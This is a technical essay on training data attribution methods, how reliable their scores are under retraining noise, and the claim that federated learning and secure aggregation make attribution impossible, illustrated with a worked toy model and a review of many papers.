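Other researchers have changed the penalty or the type of model. *Representer Point Selection for Explaining Regularized High-dimensional Models* (Tsai, Yu and colleagues, 2023) extends the theorem to penalties that set many weights to zero or simplify a large table of weights, as in recommender systems. When a penalty sets a feature's weight to zero, the similarity ignores that feature. *Adapting and Evaluating Influence-Estimation Methods for Gradient-Boosted Decision Trees* (2022) describes a version for decision trees, which have no last layer and need a different measure of similarity. *Sparse, Efficient and Explainable Data Attribution with DualXDA* (2024) replaces the last layer with a support vector machine, a classifier that depends only on examples near or across the boundary between classes. All other examples get a score of zero, which makes the explanations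 shorter.

The method fits best when the model being explained is itself linear. *What Does Animal Re-Identification Learn?* (2026) applies it to probes, simple linear classifiers that researchers train on a network's internal features to see what those features represent. The scores show which individual animals contributed most to a probe, but not how the underlying network learned its features.

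Once the last layer is fitted, anyone with the model, λ, n, a training example and the test example can compute that training example's share of the prediction without seeing the rest of the data. Fitting the layer to a precise stationary point is harder to divide up, because every training example contributes to the gradient that has to reach zero.

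## How far the scores can be trusted

Attribution scores have no ground truth, so a score can be correct only relative to some standard, and the methods don't all use the same one. In the toy model, z3 is harmful by the leave-one-out measure, but its score is positive in the short TracIn run, and its representer value accounts for the entire prediction once the loss includes a penalty. Each result is correct by its own standard. Researchers still test all the methods mainly against retraining, because most people who use the scores want to know what the model would have done with different data.

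### The tests in use

The most direct test is to remove training examples one at a time, retrain, and correlate the measured effects with the scores. Pearson correlation compares their sizes, while Spearman correlation compares only their order. Such tests are usually small. Nguyen, Seo and Oh (2023), in *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning*, point out that Koh and Liang reported results for one test example and a later team for ten. Li and colleagues ran a more thorough test, removing each of 50 sequences from a set of 1,024 and repeating the procedure with 50 random seeds, which took 2,550 training runs. The scores from LoGra, the projection method described earlier, had a correlation of about 0.36 with the measured effects, where 1 is perfect agreement.

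Removing many top-ranked examples at once has a larger effect than removing one, so it is easier to measure. Researchers usually compare this effect with that of removing the same number of examples at random. This test is easy to pass, because a ranking passes if enough of the removed examples matter, even if many don't.

Label-error detection, the flipped-label test from earlier sections, needs no retraining, but it doesn't show whether a method links predictions to the right training examples.

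The linear datamodeling score, which Park and colleagues introduced with TRAK, has become the standard measure. It takes four steps:

1. Draw random subsets of the training data and train a model on each. The software library *dattri* (2024) uses 50 subsets, each containing half the data.
2. For each subset, add up the attribution scores of the examples in it. The sum is the prediction of how well that model will do on a test example.
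3. Compute the Spearman correlation between the predictions and the actual outputs.
4. Average the result over many test examples.

The toy model has three subsets of two examples. A higher sum of scores should mean a lower test loss.

| Training subset | Sum of influence scores | Sum of TracIn credits | Actual test loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| z1 and z2 | 0.208 | 0.354 | 0 |
| z2 and z3 | −0.042 | 0.388 | 0.180 |
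| z1 and z3 | −0.167 | 0.224 | 1.125 |

The influence function ranks the subsets correctly and gets a perfect score of 1. TracIn swaps the best two and gets 0.5. The score depends only on order, so it doesn't penalize the influence function for underestimating the effect of z2 by a factor of six.

Adding up scores also ignores interactions between examples. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) describes a method designed to capture these interactions. On a task with twelve groups of training data, the method's direct predictions correlated with the retrained outcomes at 0.164, but its linear datamodeling score was only 0.031.

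### How random variation can drown one example

Retraining is an unreliable standard because its result varies between runs. The short toy run, which visited z1, z2 and z3 once each in that order, ended with a test loss of 0.017. Across all six orders, the final loss ranges from 0.017 to 0.052. Leaving out z1 raises the loss by 0.012 on average, about a third of the width of that range. A comparison of one full run with one run without z1, each in a random order, has a one in four chance of showing a lower loss without z1, which would make z1 look harmful.

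If both runs keep the other examples in the same order, the sign of the measured effect stays the same, but its size still varies from 0.005 to 0.018 depending on that order.

Large datasets make the problem worse, since the effect of one example shrinks as the dataset grows but the variation between runs may not. Suppose removing a document raises the test loss by 0.01, and repeated trainings on the same data give losses with a standard deviation of 0.05. The difference between two independent runs has a standard deviation of 0.07, seven times the effect, so a single comparison gives the wrong sign about 44% of the time. Reducing the standard error to half the effect would take 200 pairs of trainings for this one document. But if removing any one of a hundred such documents raises the loss by 0.01 and the effects add up, removing all of them raises it by 1, which one pair of trainings would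 show clearly.

Nguyen and colleagues measured this variation in small image networks. They trained with and without each training image, ten times each, and used five late checkpoints from every run. For each pair of a training and a test image, they tested whether the leave-one-out effect differed from zero. By convention, an effect counts as distinguishable from noise if its p-value is below 0.05. With 150 training images of handwritten digits, the average p-value was 0.025 when only the order of the data varied, and 0.331 when the initial parameters varied. With 500 CIFAR-10 images, the averages were 0.487 and 0.692.

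They did find pairs with clear effects in every experiment, but these were rare. They advise trusting attribution scores only for such pairs. The advice is sound but hard to follow, because identifying those pairs takes the repeated retraining that attribution is supposed to avoid.

Reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, is harder still, because a small change in the model also changes the data it collects next. *RL-IF* (2026), which presents an attribution method for this kind of training, removed random sets of 4,096 samples as well as single samples, and still averaged each measurement over 32 runs.

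### Fragility in deep networks

Koh and Liang's network of about 2,600 parameters was one of the few deep networks on which anyone had shown influence functions to work. Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, tested whether they worked on others. They began with a tiny network trained on Iris, a collection of flower measurements. They could compute this network's Hessian exactly, so approximating it could not have caused the errors they found. The rank correlation between the estimates and retraining was 0.97 when training included weight decay, a penalty on large weights, and 0.51 when it didn't. Widening the network from 8 units to 50 lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56, and adding layers also lowered it.

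For each larger network, they chose the test image with the highest loss and another with a middling loss. They then briefly retrained the network without each of the 40 highest-scoring training images, leaving out one at a time. On MNIST, with weight decay, the rank correlation for the highest-loss image was 0.87 for Koh and Liang's network but only 0.22 for ResNet-50, which has 50 layers. On CIFAR-10, the correlation for ResNet-50 was 0.36. On ImageNet, with 1.2 million training images, the correlations for two random test images were below 0.15.

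The ImageNet result may be due as much to retraining as to influence functions. When Basu and colleagues trained the original model for two more passes without removing any images, the loss on one test image fell by 0.68 and the loss on the other rose by 0.07. Changes this large could easily hide the effect of one image in 1.2 million. The researchers suggested measuring the effect of groups of images instead.

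Two test images per network is also little evidence, since the correlation for the small network ranged from 0.38 to 0.92 depending on the test image. The correlation was much lower for training images far down the ranking than for those at the top, which helps explain Koh and Liang's good result, because they had checked only the top. Weight decay wasn't a reliable fix either, since three of the larger networks on CIFAR-10 did better without it for the highest-loss image. In *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions*, Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023) considered the cause still unclear and re-examined the experiments, including the procedures for validating the estimates.

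### Would another training run give the same scores?

Karthikeyan and Søgaard (2021), in *Revisiting Methods for Finding Influential Examples*, studied whether a method gives similar scores after the model is retrained. They trained a small network on 1,000 images to tell handwritten 0s from 1s, and scored every training image for each of 200 test images. Then they retrained the network, changing only the initial parameters, the data order or the batch size each time, and scored the images again. The table gives the average rank correlation between the two sets of scores. The last column shows how much of the top-scoring tenth of training images stayed the same when the initial parameters changed, where chance would give 10%.

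| Method | New initial parameters | New data order | New batch size | Overlap in top tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out retraining | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.12 | 19% |
| Influence functions | 0.01 | 0.07 | 0.01 | 26% |
| TracIn, every step | 0.69 | 0.43 | not tested | 55% |
| TracIn, checkpoints | 0.83 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 56% |
| Representer points | 0.91 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 62% |

Results on a set of handwritten letters were similar. Karthikeyan and Søgaard call all the methods extremely sensitive. That is true of influence functions and of leave-one-out retraining, the supposed gold standard, but it seems too strong for checkpoint TracIn and representer points, whose overall rankings changed little. Still, around 40% of the top tenth of their rankings changed with the initial parameters, which matters to anyone who reads only the top of the list.

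The task may also have made leave-one-out look worse than it would on other tasks. The classifiers were at least 95% accurate, so removing one of 1,000 images probably had almost no measurable effect.

Stable scores can still be wrong. Karthikeyan and Søgaard proposed poison detection as a better test. They added a small trigger pattern to some training images and changed their labels, so that the network learned to misclassify any image with the trigger. A good method should then give the poisoned training images high scores for those misclassifications. With scores averaged over 20 models, every method did this on the digits. On the letters, TracIn succeeded, but influence functions and representer points failed, even though representer points had been among the most stable. Planted poison has a strong effect by design, so this test doesn't show how well a method scores ordinary examples.

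### Changing the standard

Bae and colleagues replied in 2022 with the argument described earlier, that influence functions approximate the proximal Bregman response function and not the effect of retraining. Even when retraining started from the finished parameters, as in the fragility study, its effects had correlations with the influence estimates of only 0.22 for a plain network and 0.02 for ResNet-20. They attribute part of this to retraining itself, because its result also includes the effect of training for longer, which is irrelevant to measuring the effect of one example.

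Other researchers have adopted the new standard. *Groups Don't Move as One* (2026), a study of group influence, uses it as the reference instead of retraining. The new standard makes errors in the calculation easier to find, but the method now partly defines its own test, and a high score no longer shows what would happen with different training data. *Theoretical and Practical Perspectives on what Influence Functions Do* analyzes five doubtful assumptions behind influence functions and finds that most can be addressed. The exception is that the parameters of two training runs drift apart, which limits what influence functions can be expected to predict.

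Another approach is to include the randomness of training in the definition of influence. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) proposes predicting how the distribution of outputs over training runs depends on the data. An example could then matter because it makes a model's answers more variable, even if the average answer stays the same. The paper also derives influence functions from this framework without assuming that the loss is convex, which justifies their use on deep networks better than Koh and Liang's derivation did. *f-INE* (2025) also compares distributions, but treats influence as a hypothesis test. It reports that influence functions, TracIn and TRAK all gave inconsistent scores when the order of the data changed.

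### Averaging over models and scoring groups

Averaging the scores from several trained models removes some of the noise. Karthikeyan and Søgaard compared averages from two separate sets of 20 models trained on the digits. For checkpoint TracIn, the rank correlation between the two averages was 0.94, compared with 0.75 between single models, and the overlap in the top tenth rose from 62% to 82%. The correlation for leave-one-out rose only from 0.05 to 0.13, and for influence functions it stayed near zero. Averaging therefore doesn't make every method reliable, and it takes a lot of computation. *Efficient Ensembles Improve Training Data Attribution* (2024) looks for ways to get the same benefit with less computation.

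Scoring groups of examples increases the signal, but adding up individual scores ignores interactions between the removed examples. *On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions* (Basu, You and Feizi, 2020) adds a term for these interactions. In the toy model, removing z1 and z2 moves θ from 1.5 to 4. Adding their separate influence estimates predicts 1.92, while the corrected formula predicts 3.38. For a logistic regression on MNIST with half the data removed, the correction improved the correlation with retraining by more than 55%. For deep networks, neither version gave good estimates.

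Scores for broad groups of training data are at least more consistent. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) examines PolyPythia, a set of small language models trained repeatedly with different seeds. Each text domain's contribution followed broadly the same course in every run except one, in which training failed. The order of the data seemed to matter slightly more than the initial parameters. Consistency across seeds doesn't prove that the scores are accurate, but inconsistent scores would be hard to use.

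### Do the top documents contain what the model learned?

For language models, researchers often check whether the top-ranked documents contain the fact or construction in question. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) describes the results as conflicting. BM25, an ordinary text-search method, beats gradient-based attribution on some benchmarks and loses on others.

One difficulty is that a model can learn a fact from documents that never state it. *Under the Influence* addresses this with a controlled experiment. The researchers trained one model on the full data and another without any of the sentences containing a given grammatical construction or fact. They kept only the test cases that the first model got right and the second got wrong, so the removed sentences must have mattered. Then they checked whether influence functions ranked those sentences highly. On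 average, the top-ranked sentences were relevant, but they didn't always contain the construction or fact itself, and the results varied with the phenomenon, model size and Hessian approximation.

The researchers removed each kind of sentence as a whole. This is a reasonable test of whether attribution finds the right kind of text, but it doesn't test the score of any one sentence.

### Where the error comes from in methods that follow training

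In May 2026, *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* traced the errors of methods that follow the training run to three sources. It avoided most of the variation between runs by using a narrower standard, the effect of leaving an example out of a single step while everything else in the run stays the same.

The largest mismatch between the formula and the actual training was the optimizer. Replacing plain gradient descent with AdamW in the formula raised the rank correlation with the true effects from 0.48 to 0.84 in one GPT-2 test and from 0.33 to 0.67 in one Llama 3.2-1B test.

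Most of the remaining error came from treating each training step's effect as linear. This error grows with the learning rate and the number of steps left. At the highest learning rate tested for Llama, even the corrected method reached only 0.28, and for a small image network it reached 0.09. The third source of error, rounding and other differences in the hardware's arithmetic, mattered little.

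The researchers also derived a formula that estimates the error in each example's score without retraining. Its estimates had rank correlations of 0.83 to 0.89 with the actual size of the error. This could be the most useful result for practitioners, because it could help them identify which scores to distrust. But even a score that is accurate by this standard describes an example's effect at one step of one run, and the effect may differ in another.

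### Cheaper retraining tests

Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, worked out in November how much random variation lowers the linear datamodeling score. If λ is the variance between repeated trainings on the same subset, divided by the variance between subsets, and R is the number of trainings per subset, then

measured correlation = true correlation / √(1 + λ/R)

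This λ is unrelated to the damping constant and the penalty in earlier sections. They estimated it at 3.43 for a small image network on CIFAR-10, 0.39 for GPT-2 on Wikipedia text, and 0.19 for BERT. On CIFAR-10, a perfect attribution method would score only 0.48 with one training per subset. With five trainings, a common choice, it would score 0.77 on CIFAR-10 and 0.96 for GPT-2. Some of the mediocre results on CIFAR-10 therefore reflect noise in the test, and scores from different datasets aren't directly comparable.

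Vary and colleagues correct for the noise by training twice on each subset, estimating the noise from the difference, and subtracting it. In their experiments, this reproduced the usual five-training score just as accurately with two to five times fewer trainings. A separate correction for the small number of subsets made 32 subsets as informative as 96. They could also predict how well an average over many models would perform, often from two of those models.

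The corrected score measures how well a method predicts the average outcome over many training runs. This is useful to a developer choosing data for the next model. Someone disputing a decision by a model already in use needs to know about that particular model, and the average may not describe it well.

### Judging attribution by its use

Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining*, argue that the test should be whether attribution improves decisions about what to train on. They separate five questions that need different evidence:

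- Which data contributed to the behavior?
- What property of the data might explain the contribution?
- Does the relationship predict outcomes that nobody used to find it?
- Does changing the data help?
- How do the data shape the model's internal computation?

Answering one of these questions doesn't answer the others. For example, text that taught a model a skill may be useless to a model that already has that skill.

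In a 2025 study, Coalson and colleagues used EK-FAC to find the sources of toxic language in a 160-million-parameter model. Removing the top-ranked 10% of documents reduced toxicity by no more than 10%. Removing half of all documents reduced it by 33%, but made the model 21% worse at predicting text. The scores contained useful information, but scoring whole documents mixed toxic passages with common function words and stray tokens in harmless text. When the researchers separated these and penalized only about 2% of tokens during training, toxicity fell by a factor of 4 to 10.

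Matlin and colleagues want developers to turn such findings into general rules for selecting data, then compare the rules with simpler filters on new text, using the same total computing budget for each, including the computation needed for attribution. They say their position fails if attribution doesn't do better in this comparison, which they have not yet run. This is a good standard for developers, who can ignore attribution if a simpler filter works as well, but a poor one for setting royalties or finding out whose record affected a decision, because a filter can't answer those questions.

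### What private training can take away

Private training can remove only the information that attribution would provide with access to all the data and every checkpoint. For one ordinary example's effect on a large model, that is often very little, because even with full access the effect may be indistinguishable from the variation between training runs. More is lost when attribution is used to find mislabeled or poisoned examples or to identify large groups of influential text, since it has repeatedly done better than chance at these tasks and sometimes better than simpler methods.

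The same limits apply to experiments that compare attribution on private and ordinary models. Two ordinary training runs with different seeds can disagree on around 40% of the top-ranked examples, so a difference of that size between a private model and an ordinary one does not necessarily mean that private training made attribution worse.

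## What federated learning hides, and the argument that this blocks attribution

Google developed federated learning to train models on what people type and photograph on their phones without collecting it. *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore and colleagues, 2016) proposed leaving the data on the phones, called clients, while a central server coordinates the training. Whether attribution is still possible depends on who holds the records, the gradients and the saved copies of the model.

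### One round of federated averaging

Their algorithm, federated averaging, repeats four steps:

1. The server picks some of the clients at random and sends them the current parameters.
2. Each of these clients runs gradient descent on its own examples, for one step or many.
3. Each client sends its new parameters to the server.
4. The server averages the parameters, weighting each client by its number of examples.

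Suppose hospital A holds z1 and z2 from the toy model and hospital B holds z3. Training starts at θ = 0 with a learning rate of 0.25, and each hospital takes one step per round. Hospital A's average gradient is −2.5, so its θ rises to 0.625. Hospital B's gradient is −4, so its θ rises to 1. The server then computes

new θ = (2 × 0.625 + 1 × 1) / 3 = 0.75

Ordinary gradient descent on all three examples also reached 0.75 after its first step. If every client takes exactly one step in every round, federated averaging is the same calculation spread over several computers and ends at the same θ = 1.5.

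Clients usually take many steps per round, because a phone can compute an update faster than it can send one. McMahan and colleagues needed 10 to 100 times fewer rounds this way. The extra steps also change the final model. With two steps per round, the toy model settles at about 1.61 instead of 1.5. Each hospital's θ moves towards the value that best fits its own data (1 for hospital A and 4 for hospital B), so averaging the results no longer leads to the minimum for the pooled data.

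Averaging the parameters of two neural networks can easily produce a useless model. McMahan and colleagues averaged two networks that classified digits, each trained on its own 600 images. The averaged model performed badly when the networks started from different random parameters, but when they started from the same parameters, it did better on the full training set than either network alone. This is why the server sends every client the same model at the start of each round, and those copies are also useful for attribution.

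### From two hospitals to millions of phones

Avent, Kairouz and colleagues (2019) distinguish two settings in *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning*. In cross-silo federated learning, the clients are typically 2 to 100 institutions, such as hospitals or banks. In cross-device federated learning, they are phones or other personal devices. Google trained models for its Gboard keyboard this way, as Apple did the classifier that recognizes a user's voice saying "Hey Siri". A typical cross-device run draws on at least a million devices, selects 50 to 5,000 of them per round, and takes 500 to 10,000 rounds over one to ten days.

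Whether anyone can go back to the data depends heavily on the setting. The server can identify and contact a hospital, which is almost always online and can join every round. A phone will probably join only one round, and the server has no identifier for finding it again. At least 5% of the phones in a round drop out, for instance because the battery runs low. Apps may also keep training data for only a limited time. If someone questions a prediction a year later, the phone that held a relevant example may be untraceable and the example may no longer exist.

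### Secure aggregation

In plain federated averaging, the server receives each client's update separately, and an update can reveal much about the data used to compute it. *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data* (Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a keyboard model with a separate parameter for each word. A user's update changes only the parameters for words the user has typed, so it reveals those words.

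The server only uses the sum of the clients' updates, so it doesn't need to see any individual update. Secure aggregation is a cryptographic protocol that reveals only this sum to the server. Each pair of clients agrees on a random number, called a mask. One client adds the mask to its update and the other subtracts it, so the masks cancel when the server adds up the masked updates.

Suppose three hospitals hold one toy example each. Their gradients at θ = 0 are −1, −4 and −4. We drop the minus signs, so the hospitals need to send 1, 4 and 4. The first and second hospitals agree on a mask of 40, the first and third on 17, and the second and third on 66. All arithmetic is modulo 100, so it wraps around to 0 at 100.

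| Hospital | True number | Masks | Number the server receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| First (z1) | 1 | + 40 + 17 | 58 |
| Second (z2) | 4 | − 40 + 66 | 30 |
| Third (z3) | 4 | − 17 − 66 | 21 |
| Sum | 9 | 0 | 109, which wraps around to 9 |

The average is 3, so the model takes its usual first step to 0.75. The server cannot recover the true numbers from 58, 30 and 21, because 3, 3 and 3 would fit them just as well as 1, 4 and 4.

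If a hospital loses its connection before sending its number, the other hospitals' masks no longer cancel. Bonawitz and colleagues therefore have each client split its secrets into encrypted shares and distribute them among the others. When a client drops out, enough of the remaining clients can help the server remove the leftover masks. A second mask protects a client whose update arrives late. The protocol still works if up to a third of the clients drop out. However, a server that actively cheats while the clients exchange keys could still read their updates. Bonawitz and colleagues accept this risk because phones have no independent way to verify one another's identity.

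Using masks between every pair of clients also adds a lot of overhead in large federations. According to *DisAgg* (2026), a later version of the protocol gives each client only a few partners, which reduces the server's overhead for N clients from the order of N² to the order of N log N.

### Who can see what

The table shows what each party normally has. An end user here is someone who receives a prediction, such as a doctor or a phone owner.

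| | Server | Client | Outside auditor | End user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training examples | None | Its own | None, unless clients grant access | Only any they contributed |
| A single client's update | Yes, but not under secure aggregation | Its own | Only if someone saved it | No |
| The model at each round | Yes | In the rounds it joins | Only if someone saved it | No |
| The final model | Yes | Usually | On request | Often only its predictions |
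| The test example | Only if the user sends it | If it concerns its own patient or user | On request | Yes |

McMahan and colleagues see no reason to store updates once the server has applied them. Deleting them is good for privacy but may leave later auditors little to examine. The test example may also be as private as the training data, as when a hospital makes a prediction from a patient's record. To score another hospital's training examples for that prediction, either something computed from the patient's record has to leave the hospital or something computed from the other hospital's records has to come in.

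### The double black box

Hatherley, Søgaard and colleagues (2025), in *Federated learning, ethics, and the double black box problem in medical AI*, use these limits to argue against expecting too much of federated learning in medicine. They imagine a doctor whose model gives a patient a 73% chance of developing breast cancer within five years. As with any deep network, the doctor cannot say how the model arrived at this number, a problem they call inference opacity. They say federated learning creates a "double black box" by adding federation opacity, meaning that nobody can access, analyze or curate all the training data. Each hospital can examine only its own records, and the developers can examine none.

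The argument's consequences mostly concern safety and responsibility. Developers cannot check whether the combined data represent all patient groups, or look for records that an attacker has altered. If one hospital contributes poor data and patients elsewhere receive the wrong treatment, it may be impossible to find out which hospital was responsible.

They also claim that federated learning blocks training data attribution, including influence sketching, influence functions, TracIn and representer point selection. They argue that federated learning is designed to guarantee that nobody can make inferences about the training data from the model's output, while attribution depends on such inferences. They make the same claim about differentially private training, citing a 2023 theorem by Rust and Søgaard.

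This short passage combines two arguments. The stated reason is about inference, but the idea of federation opacity, from which the passage starts, is about access. Written out, the access argument has two premises:

1. Attribution needs the training examples.
2. In federated learning, no party holds all of them.

The inference argument has two others:

3. Federated learning guarantees that nobody can infer anything about the training data from the model.
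4. Attribution presupposes that somebody can.

The first two premises are largely true but support a weaker conclusion than the one Hatherley and colleagues draw. The other two are mostly false. The abstract of the peer-reviewed version, *Federation Opacity and the Promise of Federated Learning in Healthcare* (2026), mentions fairness, accountability and data poisoning but not explainability. The access argument is the better basis for those three concerns.

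### What each method lacks

To score an example, all four methods need either its gradient or both its features and the slope of its loss. The second premise is true almost by definition, since federated learning leaves each client's raw data with that client.

Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints*, define an attribution method as a function that takes the whole training set and returns a score for each example in it. They study what outsiders can do without access to the model, but they assume full access to the data, because without it the task would not fit their definition. Under this definition, no party in a federation can do attribution alone, because none has the whole training set. But a hospital may want scores only for its own records, and a method that works one example at a time may be able to provide them.

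The next table lists what a hospital lacks if it wants to score its own training records for one of its patients, and what the server lacks. The hospital has the final model, the patient's record and its own training data. For the three methods that explain a single prediction, the server would also need the patient's record or a gradient computed from it.

| Method | Missing for the hospital | Missing for the server |
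|---|---|---|
| Influence functions | The curvature of the loss on the other hospitals' data | The gradient of every training example, and the curvature |
| Influence sketching | The other hospitals' part of the matrix behind the leverages | The residual and features of every training example |
| TracIn, with checkpoints | Nothing, if it joined every round and saved the model each time | The gradient of every training example at each checkpoint |
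| Representer points | Nothing, if training reached a stationary point with the L2 penalty; otherwise everyone's data, to refit the last layer | The features and loss slope of every training example |

For influence functions, the missing curvature can distort the scores. With the curvature of all three toy examples, the estimated effect of removing z3 is −0.208. Hospital B has only z3, and using its curvature alone gives −1.25, six times as large. Hospital A, which has most of the curvature, overestimates its examples' effects by only 20%. In a model with many parameters, the ranking can change too. Koh and Liang's four young diabetic patients scored high because almost no other patients constrained the parameter for being a child. If another hospital in a federation had contributed hundreds of children, the first hospital would still compute very high scores for its own four, because its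 data would not include the other children.

Influence sketching fails more visibly in the toy example. Hospital B has only one example, so that example gets a leverage of 1 and Cook's formula divides by zero. A hospital with a few thousand records would get plausible leverages, but they would measure only how unusual a patient is at that hospital. A patient with a tropical disease might look very unusual in Oslo even if another hospital in the federation, in Manila, treats the disease every week.

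TracIn is the clearest counterexample to Hatherley and colleagues' claim, because its checkpoint version scores each training example without using any of the others. A hospital receives the shared model at the start of every round it joins, so if it saves these checkpoints, it can score all its own records without help. A phone that joined one round has only one checkpoint, which is much less useful. The scores also have TracIn's usual weaknesses, including that they don't account for what happens between checkpoints. This matters more in federated learning, because each hospital takes several steps on its own copy of the model before the server averages the copies.

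Representer points are almost as easy, but they require training to have reached a stationary point, which federated averaging with several local steps generally doesn't do. With the L2 penalty used earlier, the toy model should settle at θ = 1. If the two hospitals take two steps per round, it settles at about 1.07 instead. A hospital could still compute its own shares, but the three shares would add up to 0.86 instead of the prediction. The usual remedy is to refit the last layer, which requires gradients from every hospital. The derivation of influence functions also assumes a stationary point, so their scores become less accurate too.

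For all four methods, the server is worse off than the hospitals because it has no training examples. It comes closest to having what it needs in plain federated averaging with one local step, where it can calculate each client's average gradient from that client's update. If a client has only one example, that average is the example's gradient. Under secure aggregation, the server would have only the total of 9 from the masked sum, which does not show how much z1, z2 or z3 contributed.

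### Scoring only your own records

A hospital can search its own records for wrong labels in much the same way as before, because computing self-influence from TracIn's checkpoints requires neither a test example nor another hospital's data. Finding wrong labels is one of the best-tested uses of attribution.

Explaining a prediction is harder. Suppose hospital A has a patient who matches the test example, for whom the trained model predicts 1.5 instead of 1. Multiplying the patient's gradient by those of z1 and z2 gives 0.25 and 1, so both of the hospital's records were pushing the prediction toward the correct value. If training has reached the minimum of the pooled loss, all the training gradients cancel, so the same products for everyone else's records add up to −1.25. Hospital A can therefore tell that the error came from outside. With fifty other hospitals, it could not tell which of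 them was responsible, and large positive and negative contributions could offset each other in the total.

The concern about accountability is stronger because the hospital whose data caused an error may be the only one that can compute the scores that would prove it. It has little incentive to publish them, and nobody else can check them without access to its records.

In vertical federated learning, the clients hold different information about the same people, so a client may be unable to score even its own records. Hatherley and colleagues give the example of a hospital and a health insurer. If the hospital held the toy inputs and the insurer held the correct answers, neither could compute the gradient of even one example alone, because the formula −x(y − θx) uses both the input x and the answer y. The access argument applies most literally here, since no party holds a complete training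 example.

### Admitting an auditor to every site

Now suppose every hospital admits the same auditor, who may run calculations on the records but not copy them. The auditor could visit each site once to collect its part of the curvature, and again to compute the influence score of every record. If the hospitals still had their data and the server had saved the checkpoints, the auditor could also run TracIn, and every method would have the inputs it needs.

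Giving an auditor access to every participant's records would not change the model, so the obstacle must be who has permission to see them. That obstacle is still serious, because hospitals join federations largely when law, contracts or competition prevent them from sharing records with one another, and the same constraints may prevent them from admitting an auditor. Such an audit is at least conceivable for a federation of twenty hospitals, but not for one of ten million phones.

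Auditors in the federated learning literature usually check privacy protections rather than trace predictions to training records. *Federated Learning in Practice* (2024) says users and external auditors should be able to verify a system's privacy claims, which means checking how the system handles data. An auditor could confirm that a server never received raw records without learning which records affected a prediction.

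Access also depends on the technology. Google engineers have redefined federated learning around principles such as data minimization and auditability, and their definition does not specify how the server and clients divide the work. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (2026) describes their newer system, which relies on trusted execution environments, sealed areas of a processor that even the machine's operator cannot read. If the clients approved it, a program inside such an area could in principle compute attribution scores that no person in the federation could compute alone. No party would hold all the data, but that would no longer be enough to show that attribution is impossible.

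### A federation of two

*A Field Guide to Federated Optimization* (2021) notes that a federation of organizations can have as few as two members. In the toy example, hospital A sends 0.625 and gets back an average of 0.75. Since it knows it holds two of the three examples, it can subtract its own part and find that hospital B sent exactly 1. Secure aggregation cannot prevent this, because either hospital can subtract its own number from the sum to get the other's.

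The two hospitals therefore know each other's updates, and each can tell when an error came from the other. Hospital A can also work out most of hospital B's data, which consist of a single record with two unknown numbers, because two rounds of updates are enough to determine both numbers except for their signs. Recovering records from the updates of a real hospital with thousands of patients is much harder. But small federations can hide less from their members than the general description suggests, so the claim that nobody knows which hospital was responsible may be true of a federation with forty members but not of one with two.

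Removing the server makes less difference. Bak, Warnat-Herresthal and colleagues (2026), in *Does Swarm Learning Solve Federation Opacity?*, examine a design in which the hospitals exchange updates directly, elect a temporary leader to merge them, and record each contribution in a shared ledger. The ledger shows who took part and when, but not whether their data were good. Nearly all the authors work on a swarm learning project, so their decision not to present it as a complete solution carries some weight. They argue that hospitals can reduce the opacity by agreeing on quality checks that each performs on its own data before training, and on rules for audits and responsibility. Such checks could keep out many bad records, but they would not show which records had affected a particular prediction.

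### Does federated learning prevent inference?

The third premise, that federated learning guarantees nobody can infer anything about the training data, overstates what its inventors, McMahan and colleagues, promised. They wrote that clients still had to trust the server to some extent. They expected updates to contain much less information than the raw data, but warned that some could reveal which words a user had typed, and that attacks were possible even on sums of many gradients.

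Later work has generally kept to this more modest claim. *Scalable federated machine learning with FEDn* (2021) separates input privacy, which means that data holders keep control of their records, from output privacy, which concerns what people can learn about those records from the finished model. Federated learning improves input privacy, and secure aggregation improves it further. But the server still ends up with the same sum and therefore the same model, so the model reveals just as much about the data. The gradients that participants share can also expose large parts of the training data, according to *Recent advances in defending the privacy attacks of large language models*, a review of health-care applications. Another medical survey, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Diagnosis in the Internet of Medical Things*, says that without further details, "federated" describes a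 system's layout and gives no assurance of privacy.

Hatherley and colleagues agree with all this earlier in their paper. They call it misleading to present federated learning as a structural solution to patient privacy, and explain that membership inference can reveal patient data that a federated model has memorized. Smaller hospitals are at greater risk because these attacks are easier against small training sets. If federated models leak information about their training data, it can't also be true that nobody can infer anything from them. Reading "designed to guarantee" as the aim of federated learning, rather than what it achieves, would remove the contradiction, but an aim that isn't achieved doesn't prevent anyone from computing an attribution score.

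The fourth premise confuses attribution with an inference attack, in which someone uses a model to find out something unknown about its training data. When hospital A scores z2, it already knows that z2 was in the training data, because it put the record there. Zhang, Deng and colleagues likewise treat membership inference as a separate task, one researchers turn to when they lack access to the data.

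Both tasks work only if the model depends noticeably on individual records. This shared requirement may be what Hatherley and colleagues had in mind. Differential privacy limits this dependence, but federated learning alone does not.

In the toy model with one step per round, the two hospitals arrive at the same θ = 1.5 as ordinary training, so removing z3 still lowers the test loss by 0.125. With two steps per round, they arrive at θ = 1.61, and removing z3 lowers the loss by 0.185. Keeping the data apart did not reduce the effect of z3 in either case, and increased it in the second, but it made the effect harder to calculate for anyone except hospital B.

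### Where the argument holds

The argument is strongest for training on phones. When millions of devices each join one round under secure aggregation, the server never sees an individual update, no client has more than a checkpoint or two, and the examples may be gone within weeks. Even a court order to everyone involved might not recover what the four methods need. If nobody computed and saved anything for attribution during training, a full ranking of the training examples is probably no longer possible.

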